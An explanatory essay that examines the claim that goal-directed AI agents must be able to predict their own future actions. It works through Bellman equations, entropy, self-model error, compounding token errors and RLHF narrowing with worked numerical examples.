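# Whether goal-directed agents must be predictable to themselves, and what that would mean for the agents training can produce

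## Policies, uncertainty and how language models become agents

In computer science and economics, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. When the goal is many steps away, the value of an early action often depends on what the agent does later. Must such an agent therefore be able to predict what it will do, and if so, in how much detail? Someone who buys a non-refundable ticket in March for a trip in June, for example, is relying on a prediction that they will ask for the time off and turn up at the airport. If they lose interest in May, they will have wasted the money.

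*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) claims that to act towards goals, an AI agent has to guarantee that its present self can largely predict its future actions. The paper adds that a system adapted to pursue a long-term goal may therefore fail to represent the full range of possible agents and goals. Stating the claim exactly requires some terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, and one measure from information theory.

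### States, actions and policies

The standard formal model, the Markov decision process, divides an agent's interaction with its environment into steps. At each step, the environment is in some state and the agent takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a single number for how well the step went. The new state may depend partly on chance, so the model gives a probability for each possible next state. The horizon is the number of steps until the process ends.

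A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions. *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) defines a policy as a function that assigns a probability to every available action in each state. A deterministic policy assigns all the probability to one action in each state, and any other policy is partly random. The policy and the environment together determine the probability of each trajectory, and the agent aims for a policy that maximizes the average total reward.

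The word "policy" used to be looser. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, introduced it for a sequence of decisions, then remarked that comparing all such sequences soon becomes impractical. (Five options at each of ten stages already give almost ten million sequences.) He observed that it is enough to have a general prescription that fixes each decision from the current state. This is what "policy" means today, and it differs from a list of actions. For example, "take the bus if it rains, otherwise walk" is a complete policy for getting to work, but turning it into a list of actions for next week would require a weather forecast.

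An agent seldom sees the whole state. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the example of *TextWorld*, a text-based game environment in which the agent enters "go south" and reads that it is now in front of a garden, while the rest of the game's state stays hidden. Researchers call this kind of model of the environment partially observable. The policy then has to choose actions based on the history of observations and actions so far, and a trajectory is a record of observations and actions. These are the usual meanings of "policy" and "trajectory" for agents built on language models.

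### The value of a state

The value of a state is the total reward that an agent can expect from that state onwards if it acts as well as possible. The Bellman equation expresses this value through the values of the states that may come next. In the form that Li and colleagues use, slightly abbreviated, it reads:

$$V(s) = \max_{a} \Bigl[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Bigr]$$

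Here $V(s)$ is the value of state $s$, the maximum is over the available actions $a$, and $R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The sum is over every possible next state $s'$, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads there. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The equation rests on what Bellman called the principle of optimality: whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must form the best policy for the resulting state. One can therefore start at the end and work backwards.

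Here is the trip example again, with two decisions and invented numbers. Going is worth 300 points to a healthy traveller. An early ticket costs 100 points and a late one 200. There is a 10% chance that the traveller falls ill before departure and has to stay at home. $\gamma$ is 1, so later rewards count in full.

On the day of departure, a healthy traveller with a ticket can go (300) or stay (0), so the value of that state is 300. A healthy traveller without a ticket can buy one and go (300 − 200 = 100) or stay (0), so the value is 100. If the traveller is ill, the value is 0 with or without a ticket. At the first decision, booking early is worth −100 + 0.9 × 300 = 170 and waiting is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90. The traveller should therefore book, and the value of the starting state is 170. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, booking would be worth 143 and waiting 81.

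This calculation takes for granted that the traveller will choose the better option when the day comes. For an agent that follows some policy $\pi$, good or bad, the maximum gives way to an average that uses the policy's own probabilities as weights:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s) \Bigl[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\pi}(s') \Bigr]$$

Suppose the traveller, when healthy, goes only half the time, whether or not they have already bought a ticket. Being healthy with a ticket is then worth 150, and being healthy without one is worth 50. The expected value of booking early is now −100 + 0.9 × 150 = 35, and that of waiting is 0.9 × 50 = 45, so waiting is better, even though prices, the risk of illness and the pleasure of the trip are unchanged.

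### Uncertainty in bits

How unpredictable is a traveller who goes half the time, compared with one who goes nine times out of ten? The usual measure is entropy, which Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, introduced. For possible outcomes with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

and the unit, with logarithms to base 2, is the bit. A choice between two equally likely options has an entropy of 1 bit. A 90/10 choice has 0.47 bits: 0.14 from the likely option and 0.33 from the unlikely one. If one option is certain the entropy is zero, and four equally likely options give 2 bits. Action entropy is this quantity for the next action of a policy, given what has happened so far. A deterministic policy has an action entropy of zero everywhere, although its trajectories can still differ from one another if the environment involves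 chance.

Entropy adds up over independent choices. Ten independent 90/10 choices have a total entropy of 4.7 bits, and the most likely sequence, in which the favoured option comes up every time, occurs in about 35% of cases. Over a hundred such choices, it occurs about once in 38,000. A trajectory can therefore be almost impossible to forecast as a whole even when each action in it is easy to forecast.

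### A language model as a policy

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why this makes the model a policy. The state is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, the action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the text. To produce a passage, software samples a token, which means drawing one at random according to the probabilities, then appends it to the text and runs the model again.

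The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. The software divides each score by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities, so a low temperature widens the gap between likely and unlikely tokens and a high one narrows it. The following shows the effect on two tokens whose probabilities are 90% and 10% at a temperature of 1.

| Temperature | Likelier token | Other token | Entropy |
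|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 1.2% | 0.10 bits |
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0.47 bits |
| 2 | 75% | 25% | 0.81 bits |

As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of drawing the highest-scoring token approaches one. Karwowski and Douglas apply the same construction to agents in general, replacing the token scores with a measure of each action's prospects. They prove that in the limit only the best actions have any probability, split equally if several tie. Another common setting, nucleus sampling, limits the draw to the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to some threshold, such as 0.9, and keeps the ratios between those probabilities the same.

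A single token is an awkward unit of action for a model that uses tools, because nothing happens in the outside world until a command is complete. *AgentRL* (2025), a framework for training such agents, therefore treats a whole sequence of tokens as one action. The action's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. If every token in a 20-token command has a probability of 99%, the model produces that exact command about 82% of the time. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes the resulting trajectory as the task prompt, followed by alternating model outputs (such as tool calls) and environment replies, and then a final output. The agent then receives one reward for the whole trajectory.

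Many current agents also write out their reasoning before they act. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), the model samples the reasoning from its own policy, and the action then depends on that reasoning as well as on the goal and the observation. The entropy of an action therefore depends on when one measures it. A command may be very uncertain before the model writes its reasoning and nearly certain afterwards.

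### From base model to agent

Developers build a language model in stages, starting with pre-training, which produces a base model. They fit the network to a fixed collection of text, much of it from the web, so that it gives as much probability as possible to the token that comes next. This rewards accurate probabilities. If an opening continues one way in 60% of documents and another way in 40%, the model scores best by predicting 60/40 rather than putting all the probability on the more common continuation. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2025) describes this stage as behaviour cloning, since the model learns to reproduce what the writers of its training text did.

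Post-training is everything developers do after pre-training to turn the base model into an assistant or an agent. They often begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate demonstrations of good responses, and then use reinforcement learning. The model generates responses, some procedure assigns each a reward, and the training algorithm raises the probability of responses that did better than a baseline and lowers the probability of those that did worse. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from a reference model's probabilities, because without it the model can end up producing degenerate text that happens to score well. Reinforcement learning scores a model on the results of what it writes, whereas pre-training scores it on how well its probabilities match existing text.

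The source of the reward has changed too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people would prefer. More recently, developers have also trained models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and on tasks in which the model has to search, run code or operate software. The reward may then depend on whether the model's code passes its tests or whether the model has completed the task.

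Zhang and colleagues distinguish training on human preferences from training on tool-using tasks by the horizon, the number of steps in an episode. They model preference training as a single step. The prompt is the only state, the entire response is the only action, and the episode always ends there. Training on tool-using tasks has more than one step, the model observes only part of the state, and what the environment returns may depend on chance. The length of the horizon therefore depends on what counts as an action. If each token is an action, a 500-token response to a single question is a trajectory of 500 steps, in an environment that only adds each token to the text.

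Developers also choose which tokens to train on. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, the algorithm masks out text from the environment, so only the tokens of the model's own actions count towards the training objective. Such training adjusts how the model acts on a tool's output without scoring how well it predicts that output.

Li and colleagues distinguish world models from agent models. A world model predicts the probabilities of whatever text might follow an arbitrary beginning, and base models are their example. The "world" here is the world of text, whereas elsewhere in reinforcement learning the phrase more often means a model of how an environment responds to actions. Developers produce an agent model by adapting a world model to act towards specific goals, typically in conversation with users. This definition is broad enough to include a chatbot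 that writes one long answer and never uses a tool. Li and colleagues examined agent models of this conversational type, made by applying RLHF to the Llama 2 and OLMo base models, and based a claim about agents in general on the models' long written answers.

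## What it means for an agent to be predictable to itself

According to Li and colleagues, an agent's future actions must be "largely predictable to its current self". A traveller who has booked a trip for June could fit this description in several ways. They might know that they will catch the 8:10 train on 3 June. They might know only that they will take the train if it is running and the coach if it is not. Or they might not know how they will travel but be sure that they will arrive that day. An argument that a planner needs one of these kinds of knowledge may not show that it needs the others.

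### Five senses of "predictable"

The most demanding sense is *action predictability*, in which the agent can say now which actions it will take later. This comes in degrees, so an agent that assigns 95% probability to the action it later takes is more predictable to itself than one that assigns 60%.

*Policy knowledge* means that the agent knows how it would act in each situation, including the probability of each action when it chooses at random. The traveller with the train-or-coach rule has this knowledge but cannot say which of the two they will take. As *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) explains, this is because the future states are unknown.

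An agent can also choose well-founded actions while it is still learning what its own policy is. AIXI is a theoretical ideal agent that plans ahead while considering every computable hypothesis about its environment. In 2023, Catt and colleagues proposed a variant, Self-AIXI, which also models its own behaviour. It estimates the value of each action by assuming it will afterwards behave as its self-model predicts, then takes the action with the highest estimate. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes Self-AIXI as a player uncertain of its own strategy as it picks each move, and compares it to people, who make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) says the original proof that Self-AIXI is optimal relied on unjustified assumptions, and proves near-optimality for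 a modified version that occasionally acts at random.

*Outcome predictability* means that the agent can predict the result it will reach, whether or not it can predict the actions that lead there. Chung and colleagues make a similar distinction in experiments with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. One task was to predict all of an agent's next five actions, and another was to predict whether the agent would step on a particular square within five moves. Several routes can cross the same square, so the second prediction may be certain when the first is not.

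An agent can plan without listing the actions it expects to take. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined a neural network that plays Sokoban and found that it plans using concepts tied to individual squares of the board. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to predict the agent's actions up to ten steps ahead from the network's activations. These did only slightly better than a baseline, partly because it is usually unclear which of several planned paths the agent will follow.

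An agent has *cross-run consistency* if it behaves similarly in separate runs from the same starting point, regardless of what it knows about its own behaviour. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked language models each of 175 questions 20 times. Another model then grouped the answers into positions, treating two positions as different if no single agent could sincerely hold both. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of 1.06 equally common positions per question, and 71–94% of questions produced a single position, depending on the model. A model could count as consistent even if it worded its answers differently each time. The researchers avoided ambiguous questions and matters of taste, because even a coherent agent may answer those differently each time.

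Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran each model many times on the same task and divided its error into a part that recurs in every run (bias) and a part that differs between runs (variance). Variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. But variance's share can rise even when runs become more alike. For example, if bias falls from 0.30 to 0.05 and variance from 0.10 to 0.05, the share due to variance rises from 25% to 50%. Graham and colleagues dispute the related claim that coherence declines with model size, and report that on the same data, larger models are more consistent by most conventional measures.

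Finally, *predictability to outside observers* matters to people who work next to robots. *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (2018) defines it as how easily someone who knows the goal can infer the whole sequence of actions, and extends the definition to someone who has already seen the first few. The extended definition can favour a first move that looks irrational if it leaves only one efficient way to finish. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) scores a partly completed plan higher when the observer's mental model allows fewer ways to complete it, so the score depends on the observer as well as the robot. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI* (2021) points out that behaviour that is perfectly predictable under one model of the agent may be unpredictable to a person who is unsure which model is right.

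An observer can also know better than the agent what the agent will do. In *A Turing test for free will* (2013), Lloyd recalls restaurant lunches where he would study the menu at length, feel that anything was possible, and then order his usual dish, as his wife had known he would.

### Forecasting the later self and continuing from the earlier one

In March, the traveller has to predict whether they will still want to go in June. In June, they may find a ticket in a drawer and have to work out what it was for, whether they also booked a hotel, and what remains to be done. A long plan can fail because the earlier self relies on something the later self never does, or because the later self doesn't understand what the earlier one began.

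*Generative Agents* (2023), a simulation of characters driven by a language model, gives an example of the second failure. When the model was given a character's background and the current time and asked what he should do, it would have him eat lunch at 12:00, again at 12:30 and again at 1:00. Each answer is reasonable for someone who does not know he has already eaten. The developers therefore had the characters write plans for the day and consult them, along with their observations, when choosing what to do. The characters could still change a plan midway.

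The trouble here was that at 12:30 the character had no record of what had happened at 12:00. Anyone familiar with the set-up could still have forecast the second lunch, and so could the character himself, if he had a good model of his own behaviour.

A language model writing a long answer also depends on a record, the text so far. If the model opens by saying that two programming languages differ in three ways, it can later use that sentence to work out that it still has to give the third. This helps it continue even if nothing in the model had predicted what the third difference would be.

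### Three sources of uncertainty about a later action

An agent may be unable to say now what it will do later because its actions will depend on news it has not yet received, because its policy is partly random, or because its model of itself is wrong. Information theory lets us measure each of these separately.

Let $h$ be the history up to now, $A$ the later action, and $O$ what the agent will observe between now and then. Then

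$$H(A \mid h) = I(A;O \mid h) + H(A \mid h,O)$$

The left-hand side is the entropy of the later action given what has happened so far. The mutual information, $I(A;O \mid h)$, is the average number of bits by which the news will reduce this uncertainty. $H(A \mid h,O)$ is the uncertainty left after the news arrives, which comes from the randomness of the policy.

Neither term mentions what the agent believes about itself. For that, suppose that the agent's self-model assigns probability $q(a \mid h,O)$ to each action $a$, while the policy's true probability is $\pi(a \mid h,O)$. A standard way to score such a forecast is log loss, $-\log_2$ of the probability that it gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 50% for the actual action costs 1 bit, 99% costs 0.01 bits, and 1% costs 6.6 bits. Averaged over the possible news and actions, the self-model's loss is

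$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log_2 q(A \mid h,O)\bigr] = H(A \mid h,O) + \mathbb{E}_{O \mid h}\Bigl[\sum_a \pi(a \mid h,O)\log_2\frac{\pi(a \mid h,O)}{q(a \mid h,O)}\Bigr]$$

The last term is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the self-model from the policy, which is the extra loss from forecasting with the wrong probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the self-model gives the correct probabilities in every situation that can arise.

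For example, an agent might approach a traffic light that is equally likely to be red or green. Its rule is to stop on red and go on green, and it follows the rule 90% of the time. Before it sees the light, it is equally likely to stop or go, so the uncertainty about its action is 1 bit. Once it sees the light, it has a 90% chance of taking the action the rule prescribes, so the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits. The light therefore accounts for 0.53 bits of the original uncertainty, and the agent's own randomness accounts for the other 0.47.

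Now suppose the agent believes it follows the rule 99% of the time. When it knows the colour of the light, its average loss is 0.9 × 0.0145 + 0.1 × 6.64 = 0.68 bits, which is 0.21 bits more than the 0.47 it would lose with a correct self-model. Before the light appears, however, the agent forecasts a 50% chance of stopping, which is correct because its errors for the two colours cancel out. Its overconfidence makes its predictions worse only when it relies on a conditional forecast, such as "if the light is red, I will stop".

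Removing the uncertainty that comes from news can make an agent perform worse. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* (Liu and Gershman, 2025) uses the term "policy complexity" for the mutual information between states and actions. It is high for a deterministic policy that takes a different action in each state, and zero for a policy that ignores the state, whether by acting at random or by always doing the same thing. One of the paper's example tasks has six equally likely states, each with its own best action. An agent that always takes the best action has 2.58 bits of uncertainty about its action before it learns the state, all of it due to news. It would be perfectly predictable to itself if it took the same action every time, but then it would choose the best action in only one of the six states.

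An agent can reduce the error in its self-model without changing how it acts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies idealized agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations, and so have to learn about themselves as well as the world. If such an agent's initial hypotheses include the true description of the agent and its environment, its predictions converge to the true probabilities. At the traffic light, this learning would remove the 0.21 bits. The other two amounts would stay the same, because the light would still be unpredictable and the agent would still break its rule one time in ten.

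The Sokoban experiments come close to isolating errors in the forecaster's model. In the basic version, the puzzle involves no chance and the agents always take their top-ranked action, so almost nothing about the next five moves is random. Yet a predictor that saw only the current state and action correctly forecast all five moves of MuZero, an agent that plans by searching through simulated futures, 40% of the time. With access to MuZero's current plan, it succeeded 87% of the time. Chung and colleagues note that even the plan is an imperfect guide, because MuZero searches again at every step and may change its plan. These predictors were separate from the agent, but an agent that used its own plan as a forecast would face the same difficulty.

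A self-model can also become accurate because the behaviour changes to fit it. The forum post *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* defines actions as beliefs that become more likely when the predictor holds them, such as "I grab that glass of water". If the agent at the light came to follow its rule 99% of the time because it expected to, its loss given the colour would fall from 0.68 bits to 0.08. Correcting the belief to match its current behaviour would only reduce the loss to 0.47 bits.

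### Three test agents

The first test agent is a coin-tosser. It will toss a fair coin to decide whether to spend its holiday at the sea or in the mountains, and it knows this. Its self-model is perfect, yet it has 1 bit of uncertainty about where it will go. (This treats the coin as part of the agent. If the coin is part of the environment, the toss is news and the bit belongs to the mutual information instead.)

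The second is a slow planner. In the evening, it starts calculating the next day's delivery route on its only computer, which takes all night. The orders are already in and the procedure is deterministic, so it can produce only one route. The procedure always produces a route that delivers every parcel by noon. The entropy of the planner's first turn is zero, but in the evening it cannot predict whether it will turn left or right. If it assigns each a 50% probability, its loss is 1 bit, all of it self-model error. The formula counts a lack of computing time the same way as a false belief.

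Lloyd sketches a proof that even a cleverer planner could not find a shortcut that works for every decision. Suppose some general method could predict any yes-or-no decision procedure within the time the procedure itself is allowed. We could then number the procedures and the questions, and build a new procedure that, on question $k$, uses the method to find what procedure $k$ would answer to question $k$ and gives the opposite answer. The new procedure also has a number, $g$, so on question $g$ it would have to give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible. Any general method must therefore sometimes take longer than the decision it predicts.

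Many individual decisions are easy to predict despite this result. Lloyd's wife relied on what he had ordered before rather than simulating his deliberations, and Lloyd could have used the same evidence about himself.

The third agent is a note-reader. It has ten boxes of papers to catalogue, one a day, and it wakes every morning with no memory of earlier days. Each evening it adds the finished box to a list, and each morning it picks at random from the boxes not on the list. It knows that it works this way. It could catalogue the boxes in more than 3.6 million orders, all equally likely, but it always finishes in ten days. Without the list, it would pick at random from all ten boxes every day and take about 29 days on average to catalogue every box at least once.

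If the agent also picked the next day's box each evening and wrote it down, it would know a day ahead what it would do, but the work would still take ten days.

| | Coin-tosser | Slow planner | Note-reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action predictability | No | Not until the calculation ends | No |
| Policy knowledge | Yes | No, only the procedure | Yes |
| Outcome predictability | No | Yes | Yes, with the list |
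| Cross-run consistency | No | Yes | In the result, not the order |
| Predictable to an outsider | No | Yes, with a faster computer | Only the result |
| Later self can continue | Yes, from memory | Yes, from memory | Only with the list |

### Which sense the claim asserts

Li and colleagues write about the current self predicting future actions. Taken literally, this is forward action predictability, which requires the agent to have little uncertainty about its later actions from any source, including information it has yet to receive. The agent at the traffic light would fail this test even if it never broke its rule, because it could not predict whether it would stop. The word "largely" softens the requirement, as does describing the actions more coarsely. For example, a model might be able to predict that it will compare the speed of two programming languages, but not the sentences it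 will write.

Their measurements concern other senses of predictability. They measured the probability a model gives to the next token of its own text, which reflects how random its policy is one step ahead. They trained classifiers to read upcoming tokens from the model's activations, which tests how well an outside observer with access to the model's internals can predict its text. They also compared 100 answers to the same prompt, which tests consistency across runs. When a model writes without tools, it receives no new information along the way, so the variation between runs does limit how well anyone could forecast the answer from the prompt. But agreement between runs does not show that the model can make such a forecast, since the slow planner agrees with itself every time and still cannot say which way it will turn.

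The theoretical part of their paper starts with randomness in the environment and then treats a base model's random policy as a similar problem. The two problems have different remedies, though. An agent can make its policy less random and still respond to everything it observes. To reduce the uncertainty that comes from new information, it has to respond to less of that information or steer towards situations where less can happen.

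Several weaker requirements would fit much of what Li and colleagues say. An agent might only have to be reliable, meaning that once it knows the situation, it does what it expected to do there. This would cover their concern that base models "go off the rails" and leave the agent free to respond to new information. It might only need policy knowledge, which the coin-tosser has, or outcome predictability, which the slow planner has. The requirement might instead apply to the agent's later self, which has to work out from the text so far where the answer was going. The phrases that recur across a model's answers could help it do that even if the model never predicted them.

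## The argument that long-horizon action requires self-predictability

Li and colleagues make their argument in two places: a few sentences in the introduction of their paper, and a short theoretical section that asks whether the conflict between acting and predicting is fundamental. Neither passage lays the argument out step by step. Together they amount to the following:

1. Success at a long-term goal depends on combinations of actions, so the value of an action now depends on what the agent does later.
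2. An agent that chooses well now therefore relies on a forecast of its later actions.
3. Uncertainty about those actions lowers the value that the agent can attain.
4. Training that rewards long-term success will therefore reduce this uncertainty.
5. A model of fixed capacity that has become more certain of its own actions can no longer represent the full variety of human text.
6. Agent models therefore cover only part of the range of possible agents and goals.

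It is hard to dispute that the best action now can depend on what the agent will do later. In the trip example, the better time to book depended on how likely the traveller was to go. It follows that the agent needs a forecast, as long as "forecast" can mean anything from a list of actions to a rough idea of how well things will turn out. The other steps of the argument need more support.

Li and colleagues hedge most of their claims. They call self-predictability "likely an inevitable aspect" of successful agent models and write that acting "may require" minimizing long-term uncertainty. They use their firmest wording about capacity, proposing that there "must necessarily be some trade-off".

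There appears to be no published reply to the theoretical argument. The forum post *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* reaches a similar view for a different reason. It suggests that intelligent systems in general may come to model themselves because they have to model other agents, which are also modelling them. The need to model other agents could arise in a game with a single move, so the post's argument does not depend on long-term goals.

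### A lock with no second try

The argument works best for tasks like opening a combination lock, where a longer code requires each action to be more predictable to keep the same chance of success. Suppose an agent knows the code, but one wrong digit jams the lock permanently. If the agent mistypes each digit independently with a probability of 2%, it will open a lock with a 10-digit code 82% of the time and one with a 50-digit code only 36% of the time. To open the longer lock 90% of the time, it would have to reduce its error rate to about 0.2% per digit. If the nine wrong digits are equally likely, this means reducing its action entropy from 0.20 to 0.03 bits per digit.

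The agent also needs to know how reliable it is. Suppose opening the 50-digit lock earns 100 points and each attempt deducts 50. If the agent slips on 2% of digits, it loses about 14 points per attempt on average, so it should not try. If it believes it slips on only 1%, it will expect to succeed in 61% of attempts and gain about 11 points per attempt on average, so it will try.

The lock is a special case because each step has only one right action and the agent can name them all in advance. Suppose instead that a screen shows a new random digit at every step and the agent has to copy it. With the same 2% slips, the chances of success are still 82% and 36%. But before each digit appears, the agent has 3.32 bits of uncertainty about what it will enter, the maximum for ten digits, and practice cannot reduce it. The only uncertainty that lowers the agent's chance of success is the 0.20 bits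 that remain after it sees the digit, which come from its own randomness.

### How errors add up

Li and colleagues make a similar point about text. They describe base models as highly sensitive to sampling even one incoherent token, and the chance of doing so grows with the length of the document. If each of $n$ tokens is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others, the probability of at least one error is

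$$1-(1-e)^n$$

which is 64% for 50 tokens and an error rate of 2%. Their paper prints the formula differently, as $1 - P(\text{error})^{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length of the document. That cannot be right, since it gives a one-token document a 98% chance of containing an error when the error rate is 2%. It would be correct if $P(\text{error})$ stood for the probability of getting a token right. The slip does not affect their point that longer documents are riskier.

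They cite *Faith and Fate* (2023), which has the formula in its correct form. That paper studies tasks such as multiplying long numbers, where a model has to apply the same operation many times, and it states its assumptions explicitly. In one of its results, the errors are independent and there is only a small chance that wrong parts combine into a right answer. In another, the model applies an operation to its own previous result. It goes wrong with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, and after an error it has a probability of at most $c$ of landing back on the correct result. The probability $s_n$ of being right after $n$ steps then satisfies

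$$s_n \le (1-\epsilon-c)\,s_{n-1} + c$$

and the upper bound approaches $c/(c+\epsilon)$ as $n$ grows. If the chance of recovery is exactly $c$, the two sides are equal. The following table uses an error rate of 2%.

| Chance of recovery per step | Right after 10 steps | Right after 50 steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 36% | 0 |
| 2% | 83% | 56% | 50% |
| 18% | 91% | 90% | 90% |

Even a modest ability to recover thus turns a collapse into a constant rate of failure. *Faith and Fate* argues that $c$ is usually much smaller than $\epsilon$, because it counts only recoveries by chance, and a wrong number rarely leads to the right product. The argument leaves out agents that notice a mistake and go back to correct it. In the paper's own experiments on multiplying four-digit by two-digit numbers, 82.3% of the correct final answers followed at least one mistake in the working. The paper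 suggests that the model had memorized many of the products, so this is not evidence of careful checking.

An ordinary language model writes one token after another and cannot delete any of them, but it can write that the previous line was wrong and continue from a corrected version. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) describes such corrections as routine, while *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) restates the pessimistic view that the model cannot roll back an early error, which may then spread through the rest of its reasoning.

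That paper's main objection is to the assumption that every token is equally risky. It proposes that a small number of key tokens determine whether a long text holds together:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

Here $k$ is the number of key tokens, $e_{\text{key}}$ is their error rate, and $e_{\text{non}}$ is the much lower error rate of the rest. With 5 key tokens out of 50, error rates of 2% and 0.01% give a 90% chance of an error-free text, compared with 36% if every token had a 2% error rate. The formula still treats errors as independent and fatal. If it is roughly right, an agent has to be predictable at a few decisive points and can vary freely elsewhere.

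Errors may also make further errors more likely. Li and colleagues expect the true error rate to be much higher than the formula suggests, because a model continues from its own mistakes. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple model in which the failure rate at step $t$ is about $\bar q\,(1+c_{\text{ctx}})^{t-1}$, where $\bar q$ is the rate on an error-free text and $c_{\text{ctx}}$ measures how strongly earlier errors affect later steps. With $\bar q$ at 2% and $c_{\text{ctx}}$ at 0.05, the failure rate reaches 22% by the fiftieth step. The paper presents the model as an intuition and does not fit the numbers to data.

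Snowballing does not affect the chance of opening the combination lock, though, because the first slip jams it. That chance depends only on how often the agent slips when it has made no earlier mistakes. Snowballing matters for tasks that allow recovery, because it makes recovery harder.

Imperfect imitation of human text is one thing that could count as an error for a base model. The model's own odd output could then lead it into situations that its training did not cover. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) compares this to a self-driving car that has learned from human drivers and slowly drifts off the road. The paper also reports an earlier result that standard next-token training can avoid this amplification of errors entirely if some setting of the model's parameters would reproduce the true distribution. A base model could thus become more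 dependable in this sense just by becoming a better predictor.

The other possibility is that the base model imitates human text well but produces text the user did not want. As Li and colleagues point out, prompts almost never fully specify the desired behaviour. A question on a web page may be followed by an answer, a joke or a list of further questions, and a perfect predictor would produce all of them at their natural rates. Better prediction cannot remove this kind of failure, so to be useful, a model has to favour some continuations over others. This part of the argument holds even if every objection to the error formula is correct.

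### From a noisy environment to a noisy agent

Li and colleagues use the Bellman equation to argue that uncertainty lowers value. All the randomness in that equation comes from the environment. They compare two extreme environments and then apply their conclusion to agents that act at random.

In one of these environments, the next state is equally likely to be any state, whatever the agent does. Planning fails there because the agent's actions have no effect, but they conclude that planning is impossible in a purely stochastic environment. A planner needs influence over what happens, and it can have influence without certainty. A child turning a toy steering wheel on a train may know exactly where the train is going and still cannot plan its route. An action that raises the chance of winning a prize from 40% to 60% is worth a fifth of the prize, even though the uncertainty about the outcome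 is 0.97 bits with or without it.

In the other extreme environment, the agent can choose freely among the states that it could reach next. Li and colleagues argue that it will always do at least as well there as in a noisier environment with the same connections between states. The inequality that they print has a loose variable on each side, but the idea is sound, and one can write it as

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') \;\le\; \max_{s' \in S_{s\to}} V(s')$$

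where $S_{s\to}$ is the set of states that the agent can reach from $s$ in one step. The left-hand side is the average value of the next state when chance plays a part, and the right-hand side is the best value on offer. An average never exceeds the largest number in it.

Reducing uncertainty can leave an agent better or worse off, depending on how the uncertainty is removed. Suppose an agent can take 10 points for certain or toss a coin for 0 or 100. It should toss the coin, which is worth 50 points on average. If it could control how the coin lands, it would face no uncertainty and get 100. Taking the coin away would also remove the uncertainty, but the agent would get only 10.

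Li and colleagues then argue that a base model at the start of RLHF faces a similar problem, since it has to learn with a highly random policy. This seems right as a description of early training. The training algorithm evaluates an opening by the rewards of the answers that the current policy writes after it, so randomness in the later tokens affects the choice of opening in the same way as randomness in the environment. The relevant quantity is $V^{\pi}$, the value under the current policy, which can be low for a promising opening if the policy is poor.

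Suppose a model can begin an answer in two ways. A conventional opening leads to an answer worth 6 points, which the model completes 95% of the time. An ambitious opening leads to an answer worth 10 points, which the model completes only 30% of the time. The average rewards are 5.7 and 3, so training makes the conventional opening more likely. The ambitious opening would be better if the model could complete the answer more than 57% of the time. But as training proceeds, the model tries it less often, gets fewer chances to improve, and may settle on the conventional opening for good.

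Li and colleagues offer much the same explanation for why trained models keep returning to certain phrases. The phrases lead to states that earned high rewards before, and the model avoids states where its inherited policy is hard to plan around. They expect this even with very different methods of adapting a base model.

The example shows how training can narrow a model, but it does not show that a capable agent has to be narrow. The environment's randomness is fixed and the agent has to work around it, but training can change the agent's own randomness. A model that had practised the ambitious opening until it succeeded 95% of the time would earn 9.5 points and be just as reliable as the conventional one. Which of the two a developer gets depends on how much the model explores and what the base model could already do.

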